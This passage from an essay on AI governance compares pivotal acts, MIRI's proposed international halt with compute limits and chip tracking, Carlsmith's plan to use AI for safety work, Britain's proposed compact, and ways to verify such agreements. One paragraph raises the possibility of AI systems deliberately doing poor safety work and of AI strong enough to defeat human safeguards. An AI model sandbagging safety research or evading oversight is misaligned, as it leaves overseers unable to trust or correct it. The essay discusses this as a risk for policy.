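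Wentworth's partial concession, about a year after his original comment, concerned AI and came before the larger change in virus research. In May 2024 the US government released a framework for weighing the benefits and risks of such research. Officials had barely begun to apply it when Donald Trump won the presidency again, and The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* described him as poised to ban the research by executive order. In May 2025 he signed an order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy. Wain-Hobson notes in *Biosomething* that the order's test is whether the research "could cause significant societal consequences".

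Wentworth's example has therefore become weaker evidence that governments never act. But this restriction followed a pandemic and a change of president rather than a careful demonstration by experts, and it covers only one country's funding. No government has imposed a comparable halt on advanced AI. The same president wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). This fits Wentworth's point that a ban on AI would be harder because far more money is at stake.

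### From a pivotal act to an agreed halt

MIRI, where much of the thinking about pivotal acts began, has moved towards a solution that needs many governments. Bourgon (2024) writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI once had much more hope in "some AI-alignment-mediated solution to AGI proliferation", because an international halt was so obviously difficult. One such solution would be for a careful project to align its AI and then use it to stop other projects.

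MIRI changed its mind for two reasons. First, it lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. Soares had already written in December 2020 that the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", and GPT-4 was later more impressive than some staff expected. Second, the public and politicians took the danger more seriously than MIRI had predicted. At a US Senate forum in 2023, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking participants how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

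MIRI therefore made policy and public communication its main work. It later summarised the aim in its newsletter as agreements to "hit the brakes on frontier AI development for a very long time". If governments won't agree to a halt yet, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose one later. Bourgon thought such efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to work than any other plan he knew of. One colleague disagreed in the same post, expecting little regulatory success within three years and arguing that MIRI would contribute more through research.

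Soares and Yudkowsky's new plan keeps part of the old one. They want people to use the halt to enhance human intelligence, perhaps by running human minds as software, and to leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Arbital's fifty uploaded researchers were supposed to do much the same, but an AI would have designed the scanner that uploaded them. One forum commenter argued that a long enough halt is itself a pivotal act, since the concept doesn't require a single actor. That is correct by Arbital's definition. Another replied that a halt enforced with superhuman AI would still take most of the world by surprise, even if one government agency supported it.

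#### What the halt would require

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's proposal in detail. The United States and China would lead the agreement together, because a halt by one country would only give the next one time to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between the two countries without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years.

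The agreement would limit training runs by the total number of calculations they use. It would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ calculations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The upper limit is low, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times as many calculations. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train stronger ones.

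To enforce these limits, governments would find the world's existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and move every group equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 16 would take about two years to reach the upper limit but only about a week to reach the lower one. Someone with a small private cluster could therefore break the monitoring rule fairly easily, though not the main prohibition.

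The agreement would also restrict research. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. Over seven years that is a factor of 2,187, compared with 44 in the older estimate that Ngo used. Without limits on research, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so Scher and colleagues think interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work could reveal most violations.

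States that refused would first face export controls and sanctions. If those failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a dangerous project. The proposal thus openly includes the monitoring and coercion that Yudkowsky accused Critch of leaving out, and gives those powers to a group of governments. Scher and colleagues accept that this could help authoritarian rulers, but they think the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

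The halt would last until researchers had a several-year record of solving alignment problems and other conditions were met, which could take decades. The authors accept that no government is ready to sign, so they propose reaching the full agreement in stages.

Bourgon told Clearer Thinking in May 2026 that the United States and China could start by agreeing not to let companies publish models that are very good at breaking into computers. Each could see whether the other was complying, because anyone can find a published model. Later they could notify each other before large training runs and count the chips in each other's data centres. He thought this had to happen quickly, since he doubted that governments had 10 or 20 years to build trust.

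### Carlsmith's step-by-step alternative

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about using advanced AI to reduce the danger from AI. In his essay *AI for AI safety* (March 2025), he argues that people need to get better at making AI systems safe, measuring how dangerous they are, and holding back their development when necessary, and that AI could help with all three. It might test models for deception, for example, or design better ways to verify a treaty.

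Carlsmith describes a race between two feedback loops, one in which AI helps build more capable AI and one in which AI helps make AI safer. He wants people to put as much AI labour as possible into safety while systems can help a great deal but are still too weak to defeat human safeguards. He calls this period the "sweet spot", and slowing development would make it last longer. No single project has to do anything decisive, and people can check the results of one step before trusting a stronger AI with the next.

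He takes several objections seriously. People may be unable to tell good safety research from bad. AI systems might deliberately do poor work on safety while helping with everything else. Finally, any AI capable enough to be useful might already be too dangerous, which is close to what Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021. Working in small steps reduces this last problem, but only if the early steps produce help that people can check.

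Scher and colleagues consider the plan too risky to rely on. Early AGIs may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, and stronger ones are more dangerous. The plan also needs AI systems that either want to help or do useful work even though they don't want to, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could be confident of this. They add that the companies hoping to automate alignment research have not published detailed plans for doing so.

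The two proposals are partly compatible, since holding back development is one of Carlsmith's three aims. But Scher and colleagues want to halt development before AI can do much of the research needed to build its successors, while Carlsmith hopes to use systems of about that level for safety work.

AI labour on this scale now exists. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that for each day one of its researchers works, the AI agents they direct do nearly six eight-hour days of work, up from half a day at the start of the year. But such figures cover research in general and don't show how much of the work goes into safety. If most of it goes into building stronger models, the feedback loop that improves capabilities is outpacing the one that improves safety.

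### Britain's proposed compact

These figures come from a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026), Britain's official testing body for advanced AI, sent to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November. The institute's leaders wrote that nobody yet knows how to make an AI model reliably do what its developers want (Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026), and reported that present safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

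The next day Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" between the members of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, gives its four aims:

- People can tell when an AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
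- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The compact is much closer to Critch's pivotal process than to a pivotal act, since it would involve many governments and no attack on anyone. But as announced, it has no limit on training and no penalty for breaking the rules, so it could turn into the unenforced statement of safety principles that Shulman warned about in 2021. It could avoid this if the standards the institute has promised to publish are specific enough for inspectors to test.

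Britain hopes the G20 will sign the compact at a summit in November 2027, ABC News reported. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Until then, Burnham is asking companies to be open and offering them independent tests. Some American states already require incident reports by law, but the compact would need the support of a US president who sees no use for international guardrails.

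The British warning depends on companies reporting honestly. The institute has done its own tests, but it relied on the companies to tell it how much of their research they have automated. Anthropic, for instance, reported that AI led 26% of its research and development. A company that wanted to avoid regulation could have understated its figure, and the institute might not have been able to tell.

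### The companies' calls to slow down

In 2026, leaders of several AI companies publicly supported slowing development together. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law, which forbids certain agreements between competitors, so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work didn't have to wait for an exemption.

On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Bourgon had described this legal risk to Clearer Thinking four months earlier. A pact to hold back a technology can count as a conspiracy to deny customers its benefits, and he said that the Frontier Model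 Forum, an industry body for work on safety, had already found the law an obstacle. In November the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the problem, and its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Whatever the court decides, the suit gives companies a reason to say less about what they would do if their rivals slowed down. Such statements are useful in a race where each company will slow down only if it expects the others to. A government could avoid the legal problem by ordering every company to slow down, because the companies would then be obeying a law rather than making an agreement with each other.

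A company gives up very little by publicly supporting a slowdown, though. A lab could announce a pause and go on improving a model that only its staff can use, and its rivals might not find out for months. Each lab would have to rely on the others' reports about their most secret work. A pact between American companies would also leave out their Chinese competitors. Bourgon thinks voluntary pacts would help but are no substitute for governments, just as nobody would leave nuclear weapons to companies that seemed responsible.

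### What could replace trust?

Each of these efforts asks outsiders to believe something different, so each needs a different kind of check:

| Proposal | What others must take on trust | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester Compact | Developers report incidents and show testers their best models | Testers with direct access to internal models and records |
| Slowdown among companies | Each company has really slowed its training | An outside auditor who can examine how the company uses its chips |
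| US–China rule on publishing dangerous models | Developers don't understate a model's skills before publishing it | Independent tests of the published model |
| MIRI's halt | No state is hiding a large stock of chips or a research team | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews and intelligence |

Chips are the easiest thing to check, because advanced AI needs thousands of them and few factories can make them. Scher and colleagues reject a system in which owners only declare their chips, because some would refuse, and China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding some. The researchers also don't want to rely on devices that report chip activity remotely, since the technology is at an early stage and owners could decline to install the software. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access.

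Several imperfect checks can work well together. Suppose that tracking chip sales, monitoring electricity use and interviewing researchers each have a 30% chance of exposing a secret project in a given year. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66%. In the earlier example of states that threaten sabotage, the chance of discovery had to be above 44% to deter a secret project, so the three checks together would be enough, though any one alone would not. But the checks may not be independent, because a government could hide the chips, the power supply and the staff inside a single military programme.

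Advances in AI since 2025 have made verification harder. Scher and colleagues wanted a halt before anyone had trained an AI that could do great harm, or much of the work of AI research, without further training. After that point, limits on training are not enough. Inspectors also have to control how people use existing models, which requires a much closer look at what companies do internally. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. A year later, Anthropic estimated that AI was already leading about a quarter of the company's research and development, so an agreement signed now would probably need those stricter controls.

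People would also have to trust whoever does the checking. Under MIRI's proposal, a council initially made up of the United States and China would know where most of the world's AI chips are and could organise action against any project it considered dangerous. Each country has a strong reason to watch the other, which is a better safeguard than one company's promise. That safeguard would protect smaller countries less well if the two agreed to exempt themselves. Smaller countries could reduce this risk by insisting on their own inspectors as a condition of joining.
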